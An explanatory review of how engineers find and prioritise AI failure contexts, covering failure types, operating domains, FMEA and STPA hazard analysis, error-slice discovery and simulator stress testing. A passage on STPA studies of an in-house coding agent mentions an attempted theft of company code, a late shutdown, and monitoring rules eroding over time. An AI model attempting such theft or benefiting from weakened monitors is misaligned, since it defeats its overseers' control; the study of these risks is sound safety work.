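# Where AI systems could fail unexpectedly and cause harm, and how those settings are prioritised for safeguards

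## Deployment contexts and why AI fails unexpectedly in some of them

An AI system can perform well in testing and still fail and hurt people after release. How much a failure matters depends on the deployment context, meaning what the system is used for, where, and among whom. Safety engineers try to find the dangerous contexts in advance and estimate how severe and how likely harm would be in each, to decide where safeguards should go first. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, from a design change to a ban on use. Most of the methods come from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, which developed them for machinery that engineers had designed part by part. They fit machine learning badly in places, because a machine-learning program derives its behaviour from data instead of written rules.

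### The basic terms, in one car

Many family cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the car's sensors detect an obstacle. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), an international standard for driving functions that can cause harm even when no part is faulty, describes one way this can go wrong. On a highway, the software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

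Hard braking in moving traffic is the hazard, a state or source that can lead to harm under some conditions. Hazard analysts would call the brake command an unsafe control action, a command that leads to a hazard through its presence, absence, timing or duration. Harm is injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment, and here the likely victim is someone in the car behind. Severity is how bad the harm is, including how many people it affects and whether they recover. It may range from a sore neck after a slow bump to several deaths when a truck is following at speed.

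Exposure is how often people or property are in a situation where the failure could hurt them, which for this hazard means how often another vehicle follows closely. Controllability is how well people or other systems can still prevent harm after the failure has begun: the driver behind may brake in time. Both feed into likelihood, the probability of harm over a stated unit such as one hour of driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car brakes for nothing once in 10,000 hours, that another car is close behind a fifth of the time, and that its driver fails to avoid a crash in one such case out of twenty. Then the likelihood of a collision in any one hour is

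1/10,000 × 1/5 × 1/20 = 1/1,000,000.

Even at that low rate, a fleet of a million cars, each on the road for an hour a day, would have about one such collision every day.

Risk is the combination of likelihood and severity, so a rare reactor meltdown and a common car crash can both count as serious risks. The definition leaves open how much risk is too much. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of American experts calls a system safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates, and adds that this level differs between contexts, even for the same aircraft in commercial and in military service. ("High-risk" in EU law is a separate idea, a legal category with its own conditions of entry.)

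### One model, two contexts

A face detector that responds to printed faces as well as real ones does no damage in a phone camera, where it draws a focus box around a poster. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a fictional fleet of driverless taxis with the same weakness. The manufacturer adds face detection so that the taxis will slow for pedestrians, tests it by having engineers step in front of moving cars, and sends it to every taxi as a software update. But buses in several cities carry advertisements with a singer's face on them, and the taxis stop abruptly whenever they come near these buses, causing thousands of collisions. The scenario draws on a 2018 BBC report about a Chinese system that mistook a face in a bus advertisement for a real one.

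The error is the same in the phone and the taxi, but in the taxi the output controls the brakes, nobody has time to overrule it, and every vehicle has the same flaw at the same time. Arnold and Toner list speed and the number of copies among the factors that make severe accidents more likely. They also include competitive pressure to release early, complex dependencies between components, and untrained or inattentive users.

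Safety engineers Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) had already made this point about factories in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They observed that a plant refining oil at high temperature is inherently more dangerous than one making teddy bears, and argued that comparing the likelihood of failure at the two plants makes little sense until someone specifies what kind of failure is meant.

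### Three kinds of failure

Arnold and Toner sort AI failures into three kinds. One is a failure of robustness, in which unusual or unexpected input makes the system malfunction. Their example is a phone app that screens for skin cancer. Its developers trained and field-tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, where it did very well. The app misses cancers among Black users, and public health researchers notice only years later, when they see a rise in late-stage diagnoses. Testers call such a group an error slice, meaning a coherent set of cases on which a model does much worse than its average.

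In a failure of specification, the system pursues an objective subtly different from what its designers wanted. For example, during a wildfire, navigation apps direct drivers away from a blocked freeway and onto side streets that are empty because the authorities have evacuated them, and the fire traps the cars. The apps work as built and find a fast route, but their objective does not account for the fire. More testing against that objective would not expose the error, because the objective itself is wrong.

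In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. In Arnold and Toner's scenario, software that assigns New York ambulances to hospitals works very well for two months, then on New Year's Day sends calls from across the city to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice the odd pattern but let it continue because earlier odd decisions had turned out well. Opaque models and badly designed displays make systems harder to monitor, and some systems act too quickly for anyone to step in.

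The brief's scenarios are invented, though most are modelled on real incidents, so they show how an accident could happen but not how often one would. The categories also overlap. Something about the change of year presumably made the ambulance software fail, which is a robustness problem, but the failure led to deaths because the dispatchers trusted the software. Still, ISO 21448 uses a similar division for cars. It separates gaps in the specification (software that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification left it out) from limits of performance (a sensor with too short a range), and it treats foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep when meant to be supervising, as a further contributor to harm.

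### Distribution shift and the operating domain

Many robustness failures come from distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to build and test a system and what it encounters in use. Even a small shift can cause a failure. The National Academies describe a racing drone that learned to fly by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it on a slightly altered track.

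The change to the track was obvious, but such shifts are usually harder to spot, and the National Academies committee gives several reasons. Camera images contain so many pixel values that every image is far from every other, which leaves no obvious line between inputs the training data covers and inputs it does not. Many projects also train on data collected for another purpose, so nobody has defined which inputs it covers. Current methods have difficulty judging whether a new input is well covered, so a system can go on producing answers, and acting on them, well outside the range where its test results apply.

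Even within that range, the error rates are high by the standards of safety engineering. The committee describes a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, as excellent, whereas safety engineers expect certain critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose because one figure measures mistakes per image and the other measures failures of a subsystem, but the gap is still wide enough to matter. The committee concludes that designers will have to build systems that stay safe even though their perception is often uncertain.

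One way to reduce unexpected failures is to limit the conditions in which a system runs. Its operating domain is the set of stated conditions under which its makers designed it to work safely. For automated driving, ISO includes place, time, environment and the state of the vehicle, such as its speed. A shuttle on a mapped route in daylight has a narrow domain, while a car that must drive anywhere has an unlimited one and will meet obstacles, road layouts and vehicles that no one modelled.

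An operating domain helps only as far as people stay within it and its description matches what the system can do. Drivers do use systems outside their domain. ISO gives the example of someone who switches on a highway function in a city, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign. Systems also fail inside their domain, as with the misread road sign, which stood on a highway, where the braking function was supposed to work. A single limit may also not suit every situation within the domain. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports a test of a driving model under increasing sensor noise, in which a single noise limit for all conditions was needlessly strict in four of six scenarios. The National Academies committee thinks the range of environments is even harder to characterise for general-purpose models such as GPT, which people use on almost any subject.

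### What "unexpected" means

ISO 21448 provides a precise way to describe unexpected failures. Its unit of analysis is the scenario, a sequence of scenes and events on the road. *What's Really Different with AI* (2025) gives the example of an automated car approaching a row of parked vehicles with a pedestrian nearby, which becomes a hazardous scenario if the car behaves hazardously. The standard's forerunner (ISO, 2019) divided all scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them.

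| Area | Scenarios | Aim during development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known safe | Enlarge, or at least maintain |
| 2 | Known unsafe | Shrink, by improving the function or restricting its use |
| 3 | Unknown unsafe | Shrink as far as reasonable effort allows, by discovering scenarios |
| 4 | Unknown safe | None; ISO lists it for completeness |

In these terms, an unexpected failure begins in area 3. Developers move scenarios from area 3 to area 2 and then to area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows this sequence in a simulator, using layouts with clutter, blocked views or narrow passages. When a layout leads the navigation software to violate a safety boundary, the engineers have found an area 3 scenario. Recording it moves it to area 2 because the danger is now known. The engineers then develop a mitigation and show that the remaining risk is acceptable,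 which moves the scenario to area 1.

Nobody can measure area 3 directly, because a hazardous scenario is no longer unknown once it has been listed. ISO instead asks developers to argue that the area is small enough, based on systematic analysis, design measures and experiments. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the current standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets set criteria, and to keep monitoring after release. Those criteria matter because the four areas represent proportions of scenarios and not their severity, so a very small area 3 could still contain a disaster.

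Whether a danger is unknown also depends on who is looking for it. Arnold and Toner took their skin-cancer app example from a 2018 article in *The Atlantic* warning that such tools could leave dark-skinned patients behind, so a developer surprised by that failure would have missed a published warning. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) calls such dangers "unknown knowns". They arise from blind spots in the assessment method and tend to surface after deployment. Better searching can uncover many of them, but it helps much less with dangers that have no precedent.

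### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that no amount of searching can find every way that certain systems might fail. He developed this theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small local fault and the operators' misunderstanding of it rapidly grew into a crisis. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two properties on which the theory rests. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between components that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others. According to the theory, a system with both properties will eventually produce a combination of failures that nobody foresaw, and the failures will spread before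 anyone can work out what is happening.

Perrow calls an accident "normal" if it is inevitable, however often it happens. A *Book Review* of his work quotes the comparison with death, which is normal although each person dies only once. Perrow argues that extra safeguards don't solve the problem, because they add complexity of their own. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

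Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied with counterexamples. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which handle great hazards and have long safety records, and called them high-reliability organisations. By Roberts's test, an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They credited habits such as a preoccupation with failure, reluctance to accept simple explanations, and deference to whoever has the relevant expertise.

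Leveson and colleagues criticise both Perrow's scheme and the high-reliability response to it. Perrow ranks nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems and manufacturing among the least, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, airlines have very low accident rates, and refineries and chemical plants have high ones. The high-reliability cases don't refute Perrow either, because air traffic control is not tightly coupled. Its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart so that a controller's mistake could be corrected in time. Coupling is therefore largely a design choice. Engineers can also limit the damage from accidents they did not foresee. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone having predicted all the ways it might sink.

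*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) draws on earlier work that treats the two theories as descriptions of different periods in an organisation's life. Good habits hold for years, while daily practice drifts from written procedure because shortcuts save effort and nothing bad happens. Then an emergency requires close coordination that people are no longer ready for. The same work points out that the inevitability of an accident matters little in practice if the expected wait for one is far longer than the system will be in service.

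The high-reliability reply seems the harder of the two to apply to AI. La Porte and a co-author described staff who "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which developers of large neural networks do not. Wisakanto and colleagues note that an analyst can break a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, whereas a neural network cannot be divided into components of that kind. Redundancy is also weaker when the backup is another copy of the same model, since an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the other fail. Loose coupling still applies to AI, because an operator can restrict what a model's output controls, or slow it down enough for a person to intervene, without first understanding how the model works.

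## Structured hazard analysis before deployment

Before operators can sensibly restrict what an AI system controls, they need to know which of its outputs could hurt people. Hazard analysis is an attempt to work this out from the design, often before there is anything to test. Two methods recur in the literature on AI. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system and traces the consequences of their failure, while system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the outcomes people want to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them.

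A wheeled robot that carries medicines and linen along hospital corridors illustrates the difference. A machine-learning model interprets its camera images, and navigation software uses the result to decide when the robot may move.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes FMEA in five steps. Analysts divide the system into components and write down what each one is for. For each component, they list the ways it can fail (its failure modes), with the cause and effect of each. They then score the failures and choose measures to prevent them or limit the damage.

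The scoring uses three scales, here from 1 to 5, for the severity of the effect, how often the failure occurs, and how hard it is to detect in time. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

If the robot's camera goes dark, the robot stops (severity 2). This seldom happens (frequency 2), and the software detects it at once (difficulty of detection 1), so the number is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. If the vision model fails to recognise a drip stand, the thin wheeled pole that a patient pushes along, someone could be knocked over (severity 4). The failure happens now and then (frequency 3), and nothing else on the robot would detect it (difficulty of detection 5), so the number is 4 × 3 × 5 = 60. Engineers would therefore work on the vision model first.

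The scores are only ranks, so their product can mislead. It can also mislead if a scale runs in the wrong direction. Sulaman and colleagues print the detection scale reversed, giving a 5 to causes that existing checks will almost surely catch. Anyone who followed that scale literally would give higher priority to the failures that are already best guarded against.

A deeper problem is how to justify the occurrence score for the drip stand. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that FMEA belongs to hardware safety, where parts break at random and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, meaning that a flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions return, until someone changes the design. The rate of missed drip stands therefore depends on the ward, the lighting and the patients.

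Khlaaf's second objection is that a list of broken parts leaves out dangers that arise from how parts interact. For that reason, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues chose other methods over FMEA for studying AI agents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). A version of FMEA for software treats wrong behaviour as a failure mode, as the drip-stand entry does. This partly answers the first objection but does little to answer the second, because each entry still traces an effect to a single cause.

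### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson has developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over a system, which can have causes other than broken parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) goes through the method's four stages.

In the first stage, analysts identify losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. The STPA handbook defines a hazard as something that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint, which is a condition the system must always meet.

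In the second stage, analysts diagram the control structure, showing what each controller commands and what information it gets back. A controller can be a program, a person, a team or a regulator. In the third stage, analysts look for unsafe control actions by asking when it would be hazardous to withhold each command, give it, mistime it or continue it for the wrong length of time. In the fourth stage, they look for loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen.

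### The hospital robot

For the delivery robot, the losses include injury to a patient, visitor or member of staff, and harm to a patient whose treatment comes too late. Two hazards could lead to these losses. The robot may move into a space that a person occupies or is about to enter, or it may obstruct a route or door that people need in an emergency. The constraints are that it must never do either.

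The control structure has several levels. Hospital managers set the permitted routes and speeds, and scheduling software assigns deliveries. The navigation software sends "proceed" or "stop" commands to the wheels and signals automatic doors to open. It receives the vision model's description of the corridor and an "open" signal from each open door. Staff can also press a stop button. This analysis examines the "proceed" command.

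| How "proceed" is unsafe | Situation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The robot stands in the doorway of an emergency bay as a resuscitation team arrives | Obstructs an emergency route |
| Given | A patient with a drip stand is crossing in front of the robot | Moves into a person's space |
| Mistimed | The command takes effect after a bed has entered a junction that was clear a moment earlier | Moves into a person's space |
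| Wrong duration | The command continues after someone steps out of a side room, or ends while the robot is halfway through a fire door | Moves into a person's space, or obstructs a door |

Designers are most likely to miss the entry for a withheld command, because they tend to think of a stationary robot as safe. People could plausibly crowd round the robot until every direction looks occupied and the software waits, as it should. One remedy might be wheels that staff can release by hand.

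The drip-stand entry repeats the failure in the FMEA table, but the fourth stage can add causes from outside the vision model. For example, the model may have detected something, but a manager had approved a less cautious setting after complaints that the robot often stopped unnecessarily.

A command can be mistimed because of ordinary delay. If 1.5 seconds pass between the camera image and the movement of the wheels, a bed moving at 1.4 metres a second travels about two metres before the wheels respond. A command can also last too long or stop too soon. The software might repeat its last command while it waits for a delayed image, or cut the command short because someone has stepped in front of the robot, leaving it stuck in the fire door.

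"Proceed" can also be unsafe when every part works as designed. Suppose the robot approaches closed double doors and signals them to open while a porter is pushing a bed towards them from the other side. The doors also open automatically for beds, so the porter assumes they have opened for the bed and keeps walking. The wall still hides the bed from the camera, so the vision model correctly reports an empty doorway. The software gives the "proceed" command, and the robot and the bed collide in the doorway.

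The camera, the vision model and the doors have all worked as designed, and the porter has followed normal practice. The flaw is that the porter and the software both treated the open door as permission to go through. An FMEA with one entry per broken part has no obvious place for this. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, give such cases as a reason to prefer STPA for systems that contain AI. The door controller could fix the problem here, without any change to the AI, by reserving the doorway for one side at a time and showing a red light on the other.

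### Direct comparisons

There is little evidence on whether analysts find more with STPA in practice. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students in STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis. In fault tree analysis, analysts start from one accident and trace the combinations of failures that could produce it. Three groups of seven analysed the software for a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-warning system, with each group using a different method for each system. The researchers counted the safety requirements in the groups' reports.

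| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best but took the longest. Its share was about 36 percent larger than FMEA's, but it took 23 percent more time, so its advantage per hour was slight. Because the shares in the first column add up to 100 percent, they only compare the lengths of the lists and can't show how much all three methods missed. Each row is based on only three group reports, written by students with little experience of safety analysis.

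Sulaman and colleagues compared the two main methods, FMEA and STPA, on one product, a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and then brakes. The FMEA found 21 hazards and the STPA found 22. Together they found 30 distinct hazards, and each missed at least eight that the other found. The two lists contained similar numbers of software errors, which is some evidence against the view that FMEA cannot handle software. The STPA described causes more fully, especially delayed or missing messages between components. Neither list included a human error, although the system's first action is to warn the driver.

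The comparison covered one system, and the STPA results came from a study Sulaman and colleagues published in 2014, so the analysts may have known them when they carried out the FMEA. Still, the small overlap suggests that a team with enough time should use both. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review techniques from other industries and similarly advise companies not to rely on any single one. They leave out techniques designed for hardware reliability and label STPA "encouraged", which is weaker than the "strongly recommended" they give to structured surveys of experts.

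*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends STPA to machine learning with a version called DeepSTPA, which also analyses commands from the development process and from inside the machine-learning component. For the hospital robot, the analysis could then include the decision about which corridors to photograph for training. In a comparison, DeepSTPA yielded more hazards, causes and remedies than plain STPA, but it was more complicated and took longer.

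### Studies of AI agents

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code and runs experiments inside the company that built it. The analysis started from a published safety argument for such an agent because no real deployment was available to study. It covered 14 entities, from the agent and its monitors to the human auditor, and listed six losses and 18 hazards. For one loss, the theft of the company's code, Mylius then developed detailed scenarios for four unsafe control actions. In one of them, staff shut the agent down too late after an attempted theft.

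AI companies' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but Mylius found no systematic method of hazard analysis in them. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. This is a reasonable expectation, but the study did not test it, since nobody held a workshop on the same system for comparison. Mylius proposes testing it with a trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare the results with the company's existing list of risks, and record the time spent.

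The best evidence on how much work hazard analysis takes comes from outside AI. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to look for threats to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably have resulted in at least four fewer major incidents, though that is a judgement in hindsight. The effort was modest for a company of Google's size.

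Carlucci and colleagues analysed a similar coding agent with STPA and two related methods. STPA examines the control structure as its designers intended it, so it can easily miss how everyday variations in work combine to weaken that structure. One of the other methods, the functional resonance analysis method, examines these variations. For example, permission exceptions accumulate, someone removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the same number of reviewers have to check more and more code. Each change seems reasonable, and no single control fails. In the hospital, the equivalent might be staff who get used to propping the doors open. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could show that such drift is possible but not that it was happening anywhere.

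### Language models as assistants

Both methods take time and expertise that most software teams lack. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried using GPT-4o, a language model, to help with each step of STPA. They chose a deliberately ordinary product, a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. Their analysis went well beyond physical injury. It listed 20 stakeholders, including local businesses, and counted a lack of personalised advice among the losses to prevent.

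The analysis identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model went through all the losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. It then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Some were useful. Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought of the assistant recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. The exercise also showed that nobody had a clear duty to check a monitoring dashboard they had just designed as a safeguard. Other items on the list were less useful, such as the lack of a central dashboard.

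Hong and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and didn't compare the output with an expert's analysis or with real incidents. The figure of 1,159 therefore shows how much text a model can generate, but it is little evidence of how many dangers the model missed. Hong and colleagues also warn that the work quickly becomes unmanageable and that developers may rely too much on the model. People still have to judge how severe the dangers are and decide which deserve attention.

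A later test suggests that this division of labour is sensible. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard cases that certified engineers had developed in car-industry projects. All concern one malfunction, in which the car produces driving force that nobody requested. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received details such as the road, weather and speeds. They had to describe the hazard and the people at risk, then rate severity, exposure and controllability. Those three ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

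Given a few worked examples, the models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk, scoring above 0.95 out of 1. They did much worse at explaining how the danger would arise in the particular situation, where the best score was 0.2. They were also weak at choosing the safety class, where the best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives every class equal weight.

The models sometimes made the dangerous error of giving the lowest class, which calls for no special safety measures, to hazards that engineers had placed higher. They did this for 14.9 percent of those hazards without written reasoning, and for 41.0 percent when asked to write out their reasoning before answering. The test covered only one car malfunction, and stronger models have appeared since. But the result gives teams a specific reason to have an engineer check the ratings even when the description of a hazard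 reads well.

### Ranking a long list

Experts working without a language model also produce long lists, partly because the handbook's definition of a hazard requires them to assume the worst conditions outside the system. Under that assumption, very few commands are safe in all four ways.

El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, faced this problem with battery-powered air taxis that take off vertically. Working with the UK Civil Aviation Authority, they identified 318 unsafe control actions. In one, an aerodrome makes an approaching aircraft with an almost empty battery wait too long to land.

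The scheme gives each unsafe control action two scores. The first is the action's severity, from 1 to 20, multiplied by the rank of whoever gives the command, from 6 for the regulator down to 1 for the pilot. The prolonged hold has a severity of 20 because it could kill everyone on board, and the aerodrome that commands it ranks 3, so it scores 60. Aviation experts provide the second score by rating factors such as disruption and how hard the error is to detect. A computer varies their ratings 1,000 times, by up to 10 percent, to test whether the order of the actions changes. The two scores place each action on a five-by-five grid.

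The project's stakeholders found the grid useful for discussion and early decisions, but it marked 110 of the 318 as high priority, leaving more than a third of the list in need of urgent attention. Ranking by position can also put a commercial problem above a deadly one. A pilot's late request to land, in poor visibility at a busy aerodrome, could cause deaths, but its first score is only 20 × 1 = 20. A regulator's delay in issuing a certificate, which costs the operator business, scores 12 × 6 = 72. The experts' ratings work against this ordering, and El Badaoui and colleagues accept that a controller's rank may not reflect the real effect of each command.

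The experts also disagreed, and two of them ranked the same pair of unsafe control actions in opposite order. El Badaoui and colleagues present the simulation as a way to reduce this subjectivity, but it seems better suited to showing whether small errors would change the order. Most of the ratings had only three levels, so a disagreement of one level is much larger than 10 percent. The scheme's "likelihood" is a yes-or-no judgement about whether existing regulations already deal with the problem, not a probability.

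Mylius's simpler answer to the complaint that STPA creates too much work is to let analysts choose the loss that matters most and, in the third stage, examine only the commands that could lead to it. They still need the full control diagram, but the hospital could finish analysing injuries before it spent any time on late linen. But someone must decide which losses matter most before the analysis has shown how they could happen.

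### Imagination and missing probabilities

The four ways a command can be unsafe are prompts, and the analysts still have to think of the situations. Someone who had never watched a porter move a bed would probably not have thought of the collision in the doorway. Carlucci and colleagues concede that different analysts working from the same documents would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards, but they argue that the methods make these judgements open to inspection. A nurse can see from the robot's control diagram that it leaves out the cleaners, which would be much harder to notice in the minutes of a workshop.

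That reply works best when the operating domain is narrow. The hospital's analysts can walk the corridors and talk to the porters, but analysts of a general-purpose chatbot have no single place to visit. Khlaaf considers the chatbot's risks intractable to assess until someone defines a narrow operating domain for it.

STPA also gives no probabilities, so it treats the collision in the doorway the same way whether it would happen every week or never. Mylius defends this for the most advanced AI, where data are sparse, the possible harm is severe, and numerical methods can fail for events without precedent. Carlucci and colleagues decline even to rank their findings, because they say estimates from public documents would give a false impression of precision. They leave the ranking to companies that have records of incidents and workloads.

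The argument is much weaker for a hospital robot, which passes through the same doors many times a day. Its operator could count how often a person appears in the doorway just after the robot gets the command to proceed, and use that count in a probabilistic risk assessment. STPA would serve to identify the doorway as a place where such events are worth counting.

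## Searching a system for failures by testing

Unlike hazard analysis, testing can find failures that nobody thought of. Engineers run the system under many conditions and work out what its failures have in common. If they have a large set of labelled examples, they can look for patterns in the errors. If they have a simulator, they can use a program to change the simulated world until the system fails. For a language model, they can use a second model to invent the situations.

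### Error slices in existing data

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers test the hospital robot's vision model on 10,000 corridor photographs and it gets 95 percent of them right. In 500 of the photographs, a drip stand is in front of a bright window, and the model gets only 60 percent of those right, making 200 mistakes. It makes 300 mistakes on the other 9,500, an accuracy of 96.8 percent. So 5 percent of the photographs account for 40 percent of the mistakes, and the robot would do much worse on a ward with large windows than its test score suggests.

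The drip-stand photographs are an error slice. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, give the formal condition. A set of cases S is an error slice if

average loss in S > average loss over all cases + ε

and the cases in S are coherent, meaning that they share something a person can recognise. Loss is a penalty for wrong answers, and ε is a margin that the tester chooses. If each mistake counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, the drip-stand photographs have an average loss of 0.40, against 0.05 overall, and easily clear a margin of 0.10. Without the requirement of coherence, the worst "slice" would just be all 500 mistakes, which would tell the engineers nothing about what to fix.

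If every photograph were labelled with its lighting and contents, one could find this slice by sorting them. Yu and colleagues' algorithm, MCSD, doesn't need these labels. It does need photographs that the model did not train on, because networks fit their training data so closely that they make few informative mistakes on it.

A separate, pretrained network first converts each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The algorithm links each photograph to its nearest neighbours and records the vision model's loss on it. It then gives every photograph a weight w between 0 and 1, choosing the weights that maximise

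Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

Here lᵢ is the loss on photograph i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if photograph j is among the nearest neighbours of photograph i and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours photographs that the model got wrong, the second favours photographs that resemble each other, and λ sets the balance between them. The tester caps the total weight at some share of the dataset, such as 5 percent, and the photographs with the highest weights form the slice. To find another slice, the tester removes these photographs and repeats the search. A person then has to look at the photographs in each slice and work out what they have in common.

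Researchers usually evaluate these algorithms on models whose bad slices they already know. A common measure is precision@10, the share of the ten top-ranked examples that belong to the known slice. On the dcbench benchmark, MCSD scored between 47 and 61 percent, depending on the type of slice, while the best earlier method, Domino, scored between 36 and 53 percent. An engineer looking at MCSD's ten top-ranked examples would therefore typically see four or five that don't belong to the slice.

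Some newer methods start from descriptions. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list conditions that might make a task hard, then adds patterns that recur in captions of the images. A second model scores how well each object in the images fits each description, and the method keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves. For example, it kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected a description of very distant cars because their errors showed no consistent trend. Its precision@10 was 0.73, against 0.63 for the best rival. It also covered 90 percent of the known slices with 102 descriptions, while the rival covered 71 percent with 3,666 combinations of tags.

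However, the test was easier than real use. Three experts had defined the slices in advance, and the researchers then replaced every model error outside those slices with the correct answer. The scores therefore show how well the method recovers failures that experts had already described, in data with no other model errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss a failure if the dataset has too few examples of it, and that the generated descriptions may be incomplete.

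Results also vary with the set-up. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses models that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then base their answer on those concepts. Grouping errors by the concepts behind them gave a precision@10 between 0.78 and 1.00 on four datasets. It also found a failure that nobody had planted, in which a model that adds two handwritten digits misread a 3 on the right as a 2.

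One of the four datasets mostly shows waterbirds against water and land birds against land, so models tend to fail on the exceptions. Domino scored a perfect 1.00 on this dataset in Zhang and colleagues' paper but only 0.53 on a standard network in Konforti and colleagues' paper. Konforti and colleagues deliberately kept the exceptions as rare in the validation data as in the training data, which may explain much of the gap. If so, high scores on such benchmarks overstate how well these methods find rare failures.

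Language models have error slices too. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 placed Montreal further north than London and said that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong and would fit a tendency to treat cold places as northern. To group related errors, the paper's method has a person label the cases where its predictions are least certain. In a test on toxic comments, 250 of a possible 12,504 human labels were enough to recognise members of one slice with 86 percent accuracy. Slices with distinctive words, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to recognise than slices defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness.

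### Searching in a simulator

A simulator can generate situations that no one has recorded in a dataset. In falsification, testers state a safety requirement, and an optimiser varies the simulated conditions until the system violates it. The optimiser needs a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the hospital robot and a person. If that gap is 80 centimetres in one run and 30 in another, the optimiser continues from the second.

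The trouble is that some failure is almost always reachable. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment, when no driver could avoid it. Their method, adaptive stress testing, therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure:

maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T), provided that the last state is a failure.

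Each x is a disturbance at one time step, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn, and p(x) is its probability given the situation at that moment. Suppose the hospital robot hits a bed when a camera image arrives late, a porter walks fast and a door opens early. If each of these independently happens one time in ten, the probability of the sequence is 1 in 1,000. If the robot also hits anyone who dives in front of it, which happens one time in a million, the method would report the collision with the bed and not the collision with the person.

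The optimiser finds such sequences by trial and error. It gets a reward for causing a failure and, if a run ends safely, a penalty that grows with how far the run was from failure. Each time it chooses a disturbance, it also adds the logarithm of that disturbance's probability to its score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among sequences that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest.

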